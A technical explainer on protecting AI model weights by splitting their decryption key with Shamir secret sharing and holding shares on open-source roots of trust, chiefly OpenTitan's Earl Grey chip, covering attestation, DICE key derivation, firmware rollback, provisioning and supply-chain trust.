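# Open-source roots of trust and RISC-V enclaves as holders of AI model key shares

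## Key shares, roots of trust and enclaves

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A developer who places a model on someone else's machines, in a cloud or a customer's data center, usually wants to keep the owner of those machines from copying the weights. Developers commonly ship the weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to a machine that has proved what it is running. The key then needs protection too, since some device has to hold it. A developer can lower the risk by splitting the key into key shares held by several devices, so that no single device can release it.

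Most of the devices that can hold a key share are proprietary features of AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA processors. Others are open designs, whose source anyone can read. OpenTitan is a complete root of trust, a small chip that checks boot code, holds device secrets and signs statements about the device. Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that processor makers build into their own products. Keystone is software that isolates programs on processors with the open RISC-V instruction set, and RISC-V confidential virtual machines extend that isolation to whole virtual machines. The question is whether any of these would be useful as an additional holder of a key share.

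As of June 2026, the reference design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* has the model provider ship an encrypted virtual machine image and encrypted weights. The platform operator starts the image on approved hardware. A key-release service checks signed evidence about the hardware and software, and sends the model key only if the evidence satisfies its policy. The weights are then readable only inside protected CPU and GPU memory, so the host cannot read them, though it controls launch and availability. NVIDIA aims the design at vendors who want to run proprietary models on customers' premises.

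The model's security depends on the key-release service, because anyone who can edit the policy of the one device that releases the key controls the model. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), an intruder takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, edits the key's access policy and decrypts the weights without breaking a cipher or an enclave.

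### Splitting the key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, gave the standard method for splitting a secret into shares. In a k-of-n threshold scheme, any k of the n shares recover the secret, while k − 1 or fewer leave every possible secret equally likely. The method works because k points determine one polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a line and three determine a parabola.

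Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three devices should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme (the dealer) draws a random slope, say 3, and computes f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11, meaning the remainder after division by 11. The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 − 11 = 2 and f(3) = 16 − 11 = 5. Anyone with the first two shares can compute the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and subtract it from f(1) to get the secret, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

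An attacker who has only the share 10 learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and because the dealer chose the slope uniformly at random, all eleven remain equally likely. Real keys need a much larger range of numbers than 0 to 10, but each share is still no larger than the secret, so a 256-bit key gives 32-byte shares.

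When any two of three shares are enough, the owner can still recover the key after losing one share and having another copied by a thief, who cannot recover it from that one share. The dealer can also add a fourth holder without changing the existing shares, by issuing the share f(4) = 19 − 11 = 8. But if the threshold stays at two, an attacker can then use any of six pairs of shares instead of three, so adding a holder can weaken secrecy as well as strengthen it.

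Shamir also noted that the dealer can change the shares without changing the secret. If the new line is 7 + 5x, the new shares are 1, 6 and 0. An intruder who stole the old share 10 from one device and now steals the new share 6 from another computes the wrong secret, 3. Changing the shares protects the secret only if the devices erase their old shares, because any two old shares still give 7.

Sharing protects the key only while the shares are apart. Some machine has to combine them to run the model, and an attacker who breaks that machine's protection at that point gets the key and the weights, whatever k and n are. A dealer who keeps a copy of the key creates the same risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND study of weight security that, at its two highest security levels, requires the key to originate in and stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a processor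 feature that isolates a running program or virtual machine from the machine's other software.

### What a share holder has to do

A share holder is the device, with its firmware, that stores one key share and controls its release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a four-step procedure for releasing a whole key, and it carries over to a share:

1. The holder keeps the share and waits for a request.
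2. The requester, typically a virtual machine about to load the model, opens a secure channel to the holder.
3. The requester sends a signed attestation document that contains a freshly made public key.
4. The holder checks the document, encrypts the share to that public key and returns it.

The host that relays the traffic cannot replace the public key with its own, because the signed document contains it. The requester repeats the exchange with a second holder and then interpolates the shares to recover the model key.

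The holder has to keep the share secret, check the requester's attestation, apply a release rule that sets which software versions and machines can receive the share and how often, and encrypt the share to the requester. It also has to resist rollback, in which an attacker returns software to an old version with a known flaw. The attacker may reinstall old firmware on the holder, or may start a retired version of the requester's software that the release rule still accepts and use its flaw to extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the second attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

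Three kinds of device could do these tasks. A root of trust runs only its own small firmware. An enclave is a single isolated program in a TEE, as in Intel's SGX. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine in a TEE, as with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the processor encrypts this machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor, the program that schedules virtual machines. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between SGX and SEV. Developers using SGX must divide an application into trusted and untrusted parts. They can avoid that work with SEV, but then the code that must be free of flaws includes the whole guest operating system.

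| Task | Root of trust | Enclave | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a 32-byte share secret | Yes, on the chip or encrypted under a device key | Yes, in protected memory or encrypted under a processor key | Yes while running; some platforms lack protected persistent storage |
| Check the requester's attestation | Yes, if the firmware has a certificate parser and the right root keys | Yes | Yes |
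| Apply a release rule | A short, fixed rule | Any program | Any program, with logs and human approval |
| Encrypt the share to the requester | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resist rollback | Yes, with version counters in hardware | In part: the host can restore old files | In part, for the same reason |
| Run a large model | No | Rarely practical | Yes, with an attested GPU |

The last row reflects the difference in size between a model and a root of trust's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, 500 billion parameters fill 500 gigabytes, about 16 billion times the size of a key share. A root of trust typically has kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory, a slow processor and no fast path to a GPU. It can protect a share of the key, but the model has to run in a TEE elsewhere.

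### Attestation, endorsement and DICE

Attestation is a signed report identifying a device and the code it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines seven roles, four of which matter most for releasing a key. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against known good values. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing the key to a machine-learning model, one of the document's use cases. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence. In the exchange above, the requester is the attester and the share holder is the relying party, though the holder may also act as the verifier.

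A device might start in three stages: code in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and an operating system kernel. Before starting the bootloader, the ROM code computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the bootloader changes. The bootloader does the same with the kernel, and the device's report contains both hashes. Nothing runs before the ROM code to measure it, so someone has to vouch for it. This endorsement is often a certificate in which the manufacturer signs a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. Birkholz and colleagues note that "root of trust" mostly refers to components like this, which have an endorsement but no evidence.

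The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) ties these hashes to secrets, so that altered code comes up with different keys. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* starts from a unique device secret of at least 256 bits, which the hardware locks before any changeable software runs. In simplified form, with KDF for a function that derives one secret from another and H for a hash:

```
secret 1 = KDF(device secret, H(bootloader, settings))
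secret 2 = KDF(secret 1, H(kernel, settings))
```

Each result is 32 bytes long. The bootloader receives secret 1, derives secret 2 from it, and must destroy or lock secret 1 before the kernel starts. The device also derives a key pair from each secret, and each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key that includes that stage's measured hash. The verifier follows this chain from the manufacturer's signature down to the kernel. If an attacker alters the bootloader, the device derives a different secret 1 and a different key, and the certificate for that key contains a hash that the verifier does not recognize. OpenTitan and Caliptra each build their own key hierarchy on this principle.

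A share stored under secret 2 would become unreadable at the first software update, because the update changes the hash. Google's profile therefore adds a series of sealing secrets derived from stable inputs rather than the code, chiefly the authority whose signature the device accepts on its firmware. As a result, every validly signed firmware version gets the same sealing secret. The owner of the signing key can write firmware that reads out the share, and an attacker who reinstalls an old, signed, flawed version may also be able to read it. Google's versioned keys protect against the reinstalled version but not against the owner of the signing key. They use extra hardware that lets software derive keys for its own version and earlier ones but not for later ones, so if the device re-encrypts the share after each update, older firmware cannot decrypt it.

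The chain also depends on how the device secret got into the chip. Google allows a facility to generate the secret and a certificate in advance, and the factory then writes both into the chip. The buyer has to believe that nobody kept a copy of the secret. Alternatively, the chip mixes at least 256 bits of its own randomness with at least 256 bits from outside, and a certificate authority in the factory signs the resulting public key. In a variant, the manufacturer keeps only a hash of the public key, and an online authority issues the certificate on demand. When the mixing happens on the chip, nobody else needs to see the secret, but a dishonest certifier could still endorse a key stored on a laptop instead of in a chip. Birkholz and colleagues mention that owners can run an endorser for their own devices, so that they have to trust only machines they physically control.

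### From RTL to a finished chip

Engineers describe a digital chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what values the chip stores and how they change on each clock tick. A synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs place the gates and route the wires to produce a geometric layout. The foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit, layer by layer, on silicon wafers. Test engineers then check the chips, a packaging firm cuts and encloses them, and someone writes secrets and settings into one-time-programmable memory.

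An open design usually covers only the start of this path. The RTL is public, and often the firmware is too, but the gate library, memory blocks and analog parts (clocks, sensors, the noise source for random numbers) tend to come from the foundry or from suppliers under confidentiality agreements. A reader can check the RTL for logic errors, but cannot tell from it whether a particular chip contains that logic and nothing else. ROM code also becomes part of the masks, so correcting an error in it generally means making new chips.

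### Six dependencies, and what "independent" means

Every share holder depends on people at six points:

- Design: whoever wrote the RTL, the ROM code and the closed blocks. An error here is in every copy of the chip.
- Fabrication: the foundry and the packaging firm, which could alter the circuit.
- Provisioning: whoever installs the device secret and signs the endorsement.
- Firmware signing: whoever can approve new firmware, and with it new access to the share.
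- Operation: whoever has the machine in a building and sets its release rule.
- Verification of attestation: whoever checks the evidence and supplies the good values and the lists of revoked devices.

Users may also have to trust the service that verifies the hardware, which is easy to overlook. In August 2026, Cohere's *Security Model* listed what a user of its encrypted model service has to trust. The list included the processor (Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, for example), NVIDIA's GPU hardware and firmware, and Intel Trust Authority as the attestation service. A customer on AMD processors would therefore still depend on Intel.

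Two share holders are independent if no single party and no single flaw yields both shares, so using different brands or types is not enough. The messaging service Signal already splits secrets among different types of enclave. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes its system as the first deployed key-recovery system to spread trust over different enclave types and cloud providers. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the shares regularly, on the stated assumption that each TEE implementation takes a distinct exploit to break. Its prototype runs on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, the TEE of the Chinese processor maker Hygon. If one device of each type held a share under a 2-of-3 threshold, the two Intel devices would be enough to recover the key. The assumption about exploits is also weaker than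 it looks, since one physical attack, TEE.fail, works against SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

Xu and colleagues point out that even if the key-share holders use varied hardware, an attacker has a single point of attack if stealing one set of administrator credentials is enough to control who joins and leaves the group. They require a threshold of members to approve each membership change.

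Because all the holders examine the same requester, no choice of holders removes the risk of a forged report. An attacker who extracts a signing key from the requester's processor can forge a report that satisfies every holder, and they then release their shares to the wrong machine. A holder can reduce this risk by accepting only listed machines instead of every machine a manufacturer endorses, but a report signed with a key stolen from a listed machine would still pass.

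## OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip as a holder of a key share

An attacker who compromises a server's processor can read whatever that processor protects, but not a key share stored on a separate chip. Earl Grey, OpenTitan's stand-alone design, is such a chip, with its own processor, memory and firmware.

### The hardware

The chip's processor, Ibex, is a 32-bit RISC-V core that runs at 100 MHz. This table lists the memory sizes from OpenTitan's datasheet and what a share holder would use each memory for.

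| Memory | Size | Use in a share holder |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 2 × 512 KiB | Firmware, release rule, encrypted share |
| Main SRAM | 128 KiB | The request under examination |
| Retention SRAM | 4 KiB | Messages that have to survive a reset |
| ROM | 32 KiB | First boot code |
| One-time-programmable memory | 2 KiB | Root key, public keys for boot |

Ibex leaves most cryptography to dedicated blocks. One performs AES encryption, two compute hashes and keyed hashes (HMAC and KMAC), and a programmable big-number accelerator, OTBN, does the arithmetic for RSA and elliptic curves. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) explains that to use OTBN, Ibex copies a program and its data into OTBN's memory, starts the program and checks a register until it finishes. By default, the AES block masks each secret value by splitting it into random parts, so that the chip's power consumption does not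 directly depend on the secret.

Much of the remaining logic guards against tampering. A second copy of the Ibex core runs the same instructions in lockstep, and a mismatch between them indicates a fault. The memory controllers scramble the data they store, and an alert handler responds to alarms from the other blocks. A life-cycle controller tracks whether the chip is in testing, development, production or return for analysis, and switches the key manager on or off. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the key manager overwrites its keys with random data when the controller shuts it down or it detects a fault.

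### From the ROM to the Owner's keys

Four programs start in turn, each checking the signature of the next:

- The ROM is part of the silicon and never changes.
- ROM_EXT, an extension of the ROM in flash, carries the signature of the Silicon Creator, the party that makes and first endorses the chip.
- BL0, the bootloader, carries the signature of the Silicon Owner, the party that controls the chip's later software.
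- The kernel also carries the Owner's signature.

According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the ROM tries a second stored copy of ROM_EXT if the first fails its check, and the chip does not boot if both fail.

The ROM reads the Creator's public keys from one-time-programmable memory. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* reserves 464 bytes for them: four 68-byte elliptic-curve keys, four 40-byte SLH-DSA keys, and a 32-byte hash over all eight. SLH-DSA is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the ROM supports a hybrid check that uses both schemes, so a forger would have to break both. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, which uses SLH-DSA's older name, reports that each SLH-DSA verification takes about 9.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for booting.

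As the chip boots, the key manager derives a chain of keys. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the steps, abbreviated here, with KDF for a keyed hash that outputs 256 bits:

```
CreatorRootKey       = KDF(RootKey, hardware secret, ROM hash,
                           life-cycle state, device ID, binding 1)
OwnerIntermediateKey = KDF(CreatorRootKey, Creator seed, binding 2)
OwnerRootKey         = KDF(OwnerIntermediateKey, Owner seed, binding 3)
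storage key          = KDF(OwnerRootKey, version, key ID, salt, constant)
```

RootKey is stored in one-time-programmable memory, the hardware secret is built into the chip's gates, and the two seeds are stored in flash pages that the Owner's software cannot read. *Theory of Operation* shows each seed entering one step earlier, but the final key depends on both seeds in either version.

The key manager maintains two versions of this chain, which differ only in their binding values. The attestation chain's bindings are measurements of configuration and code, and the chip derives its DICE identity keys from this chain. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes how the Creator certifies the first of these keys at manufacture, which lets a dealer confirm that a share is going to a genuine chip with the expected firmware. The sealing chain supplies the sealing secrets of Google's DICE profile,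 and its bindings are labels that normally stay the same across approved updates.

Until the next reset, the derivation can only move forward. ROM_EXT advances the key manager to its last stage before starting the Owner's code, according to OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT*. The Owner's programs can then request storage keys, but they cannot read OwnerRootKey or return to the Creator's keys. They can also have the key manager send a storage key straight to the AES block, so a bug that leaks Ibex's memory does not leak the key.

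### Sealing and releasing a 32-byte share

The datasheet lists boot code, tests and a cryptography library as the chip's software, so the Owner would have to write the program that releases a share. The safest place for that program is the BL0 image, because ROM_EXT includes a measurement of BL0 in the attestation keys. If the program were in a separate kernel, BL0 would have to check that kernel.

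Suppose a dealer has split a model key under a 2-of-3 threshold and sent one 32-byte share to the chip, encrypted to a key that the chip has attested. The release program requests version 3 of a storage key from the sealing chain. The AES block encrypts the share with this storage key, and the program writes the result to flash. None of the chip's AES modes detects alterations, so the program adds a 32-byte KMAC tag computed with another key. With the key ID, salt and version number, the record takes less than 200 bytes.

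The Owner also stores a release rule. It approves one virtual machine image, 20 listed servers and processor firmware from version 9 onward, and it allows 50 releases before the Owner has to sign a new allowance. When a virtual machine needs the model key, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The virtual machine sends a request through its host, and the chip replies with 32 random bytes.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair and obtains an attestation report that covers its public key and the random bytes. The host forwards the report with its certificates.
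3. The chip verifies the signatures, starting from a manufacturer's root key stored in its flash. It checks that the report contains its random bytes, then compares the image's hash, the server's identity, the firmware version and the release count with the rule.
4. If everything matches, the chip first increases the count, so that cutting the power cannot win an uncounted release. It then decrypts the share and checks its tag.
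5. The chip encrypts the share to the virtual machine's public key, returns it and erases the plain copy from SRAM.

If the report is genuine but shows firmware version 8, the program stops at step 3 and never decrypts the share. If everything matches, the reply can be as short as 96 bytes, with 32 bytes each for a one-time public key, the encrypted share and a tag.

Earl Grey can check a server's attestation report on the chip. Its cryptographic library supports RSA keys up to 4,096 bits and the P-256 and P-384 curves, which cover the attestation signatures of AMD and Intel server processors. A report and its certificates take up several kilobytes of the chip's 128 KiB of SRAM. A list of 1,000 servers with 64-byte identifiers would need 64 kilobytes of flash.

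The chip has SPI, I2C, UART and USB connections but no network port, so it needs a host computer to relay messages and fetch certificates. The host can discard malformed requests before they reach the chip, but the chip has to verify the signatures itself. Otherwise an attacker who took over the host could approve any request. The host can still withhold messages, which prevents a release but does not expose the share.

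The datasheet lists timers but no calendar clock, so the chip cannot determine by itself whether a certificate has expired or whether a list of revoked processors is current. The Owner could number the lists and have the chip reject any number lower than the last one it accepted, but the host could still withhold the newest list. The chip could prevent this by requiring a new Owner signature over random bytes it generates before each release of the key share, but the Owner would then have to keep a signing service online.

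The Owner could also move most of the checking to a remote verifier that signs a short verdict for the chip. This would simplify the firmware, but whoever controls the verifier could obtain the share. If the other share holders used the same verifier, that party could obtain enough shares to recover the model key, and the separate chip would add little security.

### After a firmware update

According to OpenTitan's draft specification of ownership transfer, the last binding value in the sealing chain combines two values that the Owner attaches to the key that verifies the firmware: a domain (production, development or test) and a diversifier of the Owner's choice. It contains no hash of the firmware, so if the Owner replaces firmware 7 with firmware 8 and keeps both values the same, firmware 8 derives the same OwnerRootKey and can read the share. If the Owner changes the diversifier, firmware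 8 derives a different key, and the dealer has to send the share again.

Anyone who steals the Owner's firmware-signing key could therefore sign a program that reads out the share. The Owner can prevent this by deriving the storage key from the attestation chain, which the key manager also permits. Only the same BL0 image with the same configuration can then read the share, provided that the Creator's ROM_EXT measures them correctly. However, every update makes the share unreadable until the dealer supplies it again. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, the other two holders can still recover the model key in the meantime, so the stricter choice is practical if updates are rare.

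An attacker might instead reinstall firmware 7 to exploit a known flaw. ROM_EXT enforces a minimum security version for BL0, and the chip rejects the old image once the Owner raises that minimum. Versioned keys add a second barrier because each signed image specifies the highest key version it can use. Suppose the limit is 3 for firmware 7 and 4 for firmware 8. Once firmware 8 re-encrypts the share under version 4 and erases the old record, firmware 7 can no longer read the share. These measures do not stop someone who holds the Owner's main key, since the Owner's configuration can reset the minimum security version.

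Transferring ownership of the chip makes the share unrecoverable. During the transfer, ROM_EXT generates a new random secret for the new Owner, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, so the chip can no longer derive the old storage keys.

### Physical attacks and certification

The operator of a data center can remove a chip from its board and attack it in a laboratory. The operator can infer a key by measuring the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions (a side-channel attack), or disturb the chip with a laser or voltage pulse (fault injection). A well-timed fault at step 3 of the exchange could make Ibex skip a comparison and send the share to an unapproved machine.

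Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, worked with Google, Nuvoton and lowRISC, the nonprofit company that hosts OpenTitan, to test Earl Grey against such attacks. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* assumes an attacker with physical access and advanced equipment. The team etched and milled packages open to expose the silicon, and located security-critical components by the light the circuit emits. It then used side-channel measurements and fault injection to examine OTBN, the memories, the Ibex core and the cryptographic accelerators. lowRISC supplied firmware written for these tests.

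The evaluation covered engineering samples and production chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that it led to "several hardening measures" and better test tools, which would benefit future chips and deployments. Neither account lists the measures, the flaws behind them, the number of measurements per attack or the success rates. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the laboratory extracted a key from a production chip, or whether chips already sold contain the fixes. The test programs are public, so another laboratory could repeat the work and publish the missing numbers. Its results would also be more independent, because Fraunhofer AISEC has joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner.

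The number of measurements an attack needs matters because a share holder can limit how often it uses a secret. If an attack needed 100,000 recordings of the share's decryption, an attacker would need 2,000 allowances of 50 releases each to collect them. The release program also checks the report before it uses the share, so an attacker without valid evidence can't record the decryption. The limit does not cover booting, so an attacker can restart the chip at will and record the key manager's derivations each time.

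Academic work has focused on the chip's design. *SYNFI* (2022) analyzes the effects of faults before manufacture. *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023) examines how faults could divert software on OpenTitan from its intended sequence of instructions, reviews existing defenses and proposes another that slightly reduces speed and slightly increases chip area. The datasheet does not list this defense among the chip's security features. These papers help designers find weak points, but they do not measure how much effort an attack on a finished Earl Grey chip would take.

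There is also little public evidence that Earl Grey is certified. In *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026), lowRISC offers paying members documents for Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but reports no certificate for Earl Grey. Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory site is certified at the scheme's highest level, EAL 7, but this does not cover the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* describes OpenTitan as containing "security certified" designs without specifying a certificate. A March 2026 list of validated cryptographic modules from the US standards institute, NIST (2026), includes products from Google and Nuvoton, but their names do not identify them as OpenTitan chips.

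### Deployment and the second generation

Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* on March 4, 2026, that Chromebooks with OpenTitan chips from Nuvoton were on sale. The first models were the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version, according to TechRadar's *Open-source security silicon finally ships in Chromebooks*. Google also expected the chip to enter its data centers later in 2026, but as of early October there was no clear public confirmation that it had. lowRISC states that Google uses the chips in "several Google products and services", without naming data centers. Fraunhofer AISEC's evaluation describes data-center use as coming "soon" in one place and refers to chips already in servers in another.

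Availability is a greater obstacle for most model developers. Google writes that anyone can buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or manufacture it, but lowRISC says the existing chips are not sold on the open market. A developer outside Google would therefore need to arrange a supply of chips with a supplier or pay to have its own chip made.

Earl Grey's protection against quantum computers covers the boot process but not the release of a share. Its attestation keys use elliptic curves, and its cryptography library offers only elliptic curves and RSA for encrypting a share to the requester. An eavesdropper could record the encrypted share today and decrypt it later if a powerful enough quantum computer became available. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, decrypting two shares this way would expose the model key. The risk matters most for weights that must stay secret for many years.

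The second generation, Earl Grey 2, addresses this weakness. OpenTitan's datasheet specifies hardware support for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on an encryption key, as well as 2 MiB of non-volatile memory in place of the present 1 MiB of flash. Ibex also has an optional mode, CHERIoT, in which the hardware checks the bounds of every memory pointer, which helps protect a program that parses certificates from untrusted hosts. lowRISC expects to continue publishing the design through the first half of 2027, so a developer who needs a chip to hold a key share before then has to plan to use the first generation.

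## Who makes, provisions and signs OpenTitan chips

A developer who stores a key share on an Earl Grey chip has to trust the companies that made the chip, installed its secrets and signed its first certificate. The public RTL does not show who those companies are or what they did.

### The companies behind the first production chip

lowRISC maintains the design. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) lists the other partners as Nuvoton, ETH Zurich, G+D Mobile Security, Rivos, Seagate, Western Digital, Winbond and zeroRISC, besides independent contributors. Not all of these are separate interests, since Nuvoton began as part of Winbond and remains its affiliate. In March 2026, Google counted more than 275 contributors and over 40,000 automated tests a night, which cover above 90% of the code and functions. Testing on this scale catches most ordinary bugs, but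 it can miss a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, produces the chip, but the source of the wafers is less clear. Nuvoton (2024) says it owns fabs for 6-inch wafers, and heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025) places the company's fabs in Taiwan and Singapore, but neither source links the OpenTitan chip to any of these fabs. Fabs that use 6-inch wafers mostly make older, coarser circuits, so Nuvoton may well buy the wafers for this chip from another foundry.

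It is also unclear who the Silicon Creator is. OpenTitan defines the Creator as one or more entities that manufacture, package and test the chip and give it its first identity. Nuvoton fits the manufacturing part of that definition, but Google could hold the most important keys. According to OpenTitan, the public keys that verify ROM_EXT can differ between product variants, and the company that commissions a variant manages them. That company can be a Silicon Owner acting as an "effective" Creator. OpenTitan's *Signing Guide* mentions an Owner's signing key in Google's cloud key service, but only for validation builds, so it does not show who signs for production chips.

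| Party | For the first production chip | Power over a key share |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | lowRISC, Google and partners | A flaw in the RTL or ROM affects every chip |
| Wafer foundry | Unconfirmed | Could alter the circuit |
| Packaging and test house | Unconfirmed | Could swap chips, or help a fake chip pass as genuine |
| Silicon Creator | Probably Nuvoton, Google or both | Can endorse a fake chip, or sign a ROM_EXT that reads the share |
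| Silicon Owner | The buyer, after an ownership transfer | Can sign a program that reads the share |

Each OpenTitan chip has a 256-bit device identifier that software can read. The first 16 bits are a Creator number, which the OpenTitan project assigns. Someone who has a chip can ask the project which company has that number, then ask that company who holds the keys that sign ROM_EXT and the chips' certificates.

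The chips are still not on open sale, so getting them is the harder step. In February 2024, zeroRISC (2024), a company that sells services for open-source chips, announced early access through Nuvoton and Winbond. That May, Nuvoton described the chip as a product for Google and "the open market". About a year later, Nuvoton's Ran Klier told The Stack that open-market sales would take much more work on services and support, and called the chip "a long term product".

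Any chips an outside buyer obtained would normally arrive with the Creator's certificates, and the buyer could add its own. A buyer with a large enough order could instead commission a variant with its own boot keys and sign ROM_EXT itself. It could also hire a specialist such as zeroRISC, which offers firmware signing as part of a provisioning platform, but it would then have to trust that specialist. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) announced cheaper membership tiers with access to the project's internal documents for companies that want to build their own chip.

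### From wafer test to certificate

A new chip has no secrets and no identity. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes how it gets them:

1. **Wafer test.** Testers send the chip a token that unlocks its test mode. They adjust its analog parts and write the device identifier into one-time-programmable memory. They can also write further tokens that the chip will later require before it reopens or leaves test mode.
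2. **Transport.** The wafers travel with test mode locked, so a thief who takes chips in transit cannot use it.
3. **Package test.** The packaging and test house unlocks each finished chip, tests it again and records its identifier. Another token then moves the chip out of test mode into its production state.
4. **Personalization.** The test equipment loads a signed program, and the ROM checks its signature. The chip receives or generates its secrets, and a provisioning appliance signs a certificate for its first identity key, the Creator Identity.
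5. **Factory image.** The tester installs ROM_EXT and checks that the chip's identity key matches the certificate.
6. **Registry.** The appliance sends the certificate to an online registry, where later Owners can look up the chips they receive. The Creator can also publish a list of revoked certificates there.

The provisioning appliance is a server on the factory floor with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys. Once the appliance has proved its identity, a cloud service sends it its signing keys.

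The process depends on three assumptions. The foundry and the test house do not have to keep any secrets. On the factory floor, only the chip and the appliance, with its HSM, have to protect secrets. The foundry and the test house do not collude to defeat the check that a certificate request comes from a real chip.

In this check, the chip computes a tag over its message with a key it shares with the appliance. *Device Provisioning* does not specify how the two obtain that key, but OpenTitan's *manuf testplan* suggests one way. During wafer test, the tester writes 32 bytes to an isolated area of flash and confirms that it cannot read them back. The bytes become readable once the chip enters its production state.

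If the shared key comes from such a value, a dishonest worker at wafer test could copy the 32 bytes and pass them to an accomplice at the test house, who could then connect a laptop in place of the chip. The laptop would compute a valid tag, and the appliance would sign a genuine certificate for a key that was never in a chip. A dealer who relied on that certificate would send a key share to the laptop.

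The assumptions cover secrets but not changes to the circuit. For example, a foundry that made the chip's noise source predictable could work out secrets without receiving them. Only examining finished chips could reveal such a change.

### Injected and self-generated secrets

OpenTitan supports two methods of personalization, which differ in who could have copied the chip's secrets.

With injection, the appliance generates the secrets. The chip first creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public key with its tag. The appliance checks the tag, uses the public key to encrypt the secrets and the certificate for the chip's identity key, and returns them. The test equipment handles only encrypted data, but the appliance has held the secrets unencrypted. Its operator, or anyone able to sign software for it, could have copied them. Because the appliance supplies that certificate, it must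 be able to compute the identity key before the chip does, so anyone who copied the secrets could impersonate the chip.

With self-generation, the chip generates the secrets from its own noise source, writes them to its memory and exports only a public key for the appliance to sign. Nobody outside the chip can learn the secrets unless the personalization program leaks them or the noise source is predictable. Manufacturers may still prefer injection because, as OpenTitan notes, an HSM generates good random secrets much faster than the chip. Google and Nuvoton do not say in their announcements which method they use. A buyer who wants the chip to hold a key share should ask for self-generation, though under either method whoever controls the appliance could still endorse a fake chip.

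Copied factory secrets would not be enough to decrypt a share already stored on the chip, because the storage key also depends on the Owner seed. ROM_EXT generates that seed at random during ownership transfer, so the factory never had it. A variant with a fixed Owner has no ownership transfer, so the buyer needs to find out where the seed came from. The hardware secret in the chip's gates adds no protection against the foundry, which has the secret as part of the layout. Every chip of the same revision contains the same value.

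### What the Owner can and cannot replace

A new Owner takes control of a chip in four steps, according to OpenTitan:

1. The current Owner erases its secrets and signs a command that unlocks ownership. The command contains a number specific to that chip and that period of ownership, so it does not work on other chips.
2. The new Owner creates three key pairs: one to sign firmware, one to authorize the next unlocking and one to approve the next Owner. The current Owner or the Creator signs the three public keys.
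3. When the chip restarts, ROM_EXT checks this signature, erases the old Owner's flash, generates the new Owner seed and stores the new keys.
4. The chip starts the new Owner's firmware. If this succeeds, the chip disables the old Owner's keys and locks ownership again.

The Creator can approve a new Owner but cannot unlock a chip that already has one, so it cannot use ownership transfer to take a chip from its Owner. Some variants do not allow transfer. Their ROM_EXT contains the keys that verify the Owner's bootloader, so a buyer who does not control those keys cannot install a program that releases key shares.

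Google presents ownership transfer as an alternative to co-signing, which requires two companies to sign each update. The Owner gets full control over its own firmware, but three things remain outside its control.

The first is the ROM, which is part of the silicon.

ROM_EXT is the second, because the Creator signs it and it runs before the Owner's code at every boot. The Creator could sign a malicious version that supplies the usual labels to the sealing chain, derives the Owner's storage key and decrypts the share. Deriving the storage key from the attestation chain prevents this too, but the dealer must then resend the share after every legitimate ROM_EXT update, as well as after the Owner's updates.

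The Owner also cannot replace the Creator's endorsement and revocation list. Even an Owner with its own certificates initially relies on the Creator's signature as evidence that a chip is genuine.

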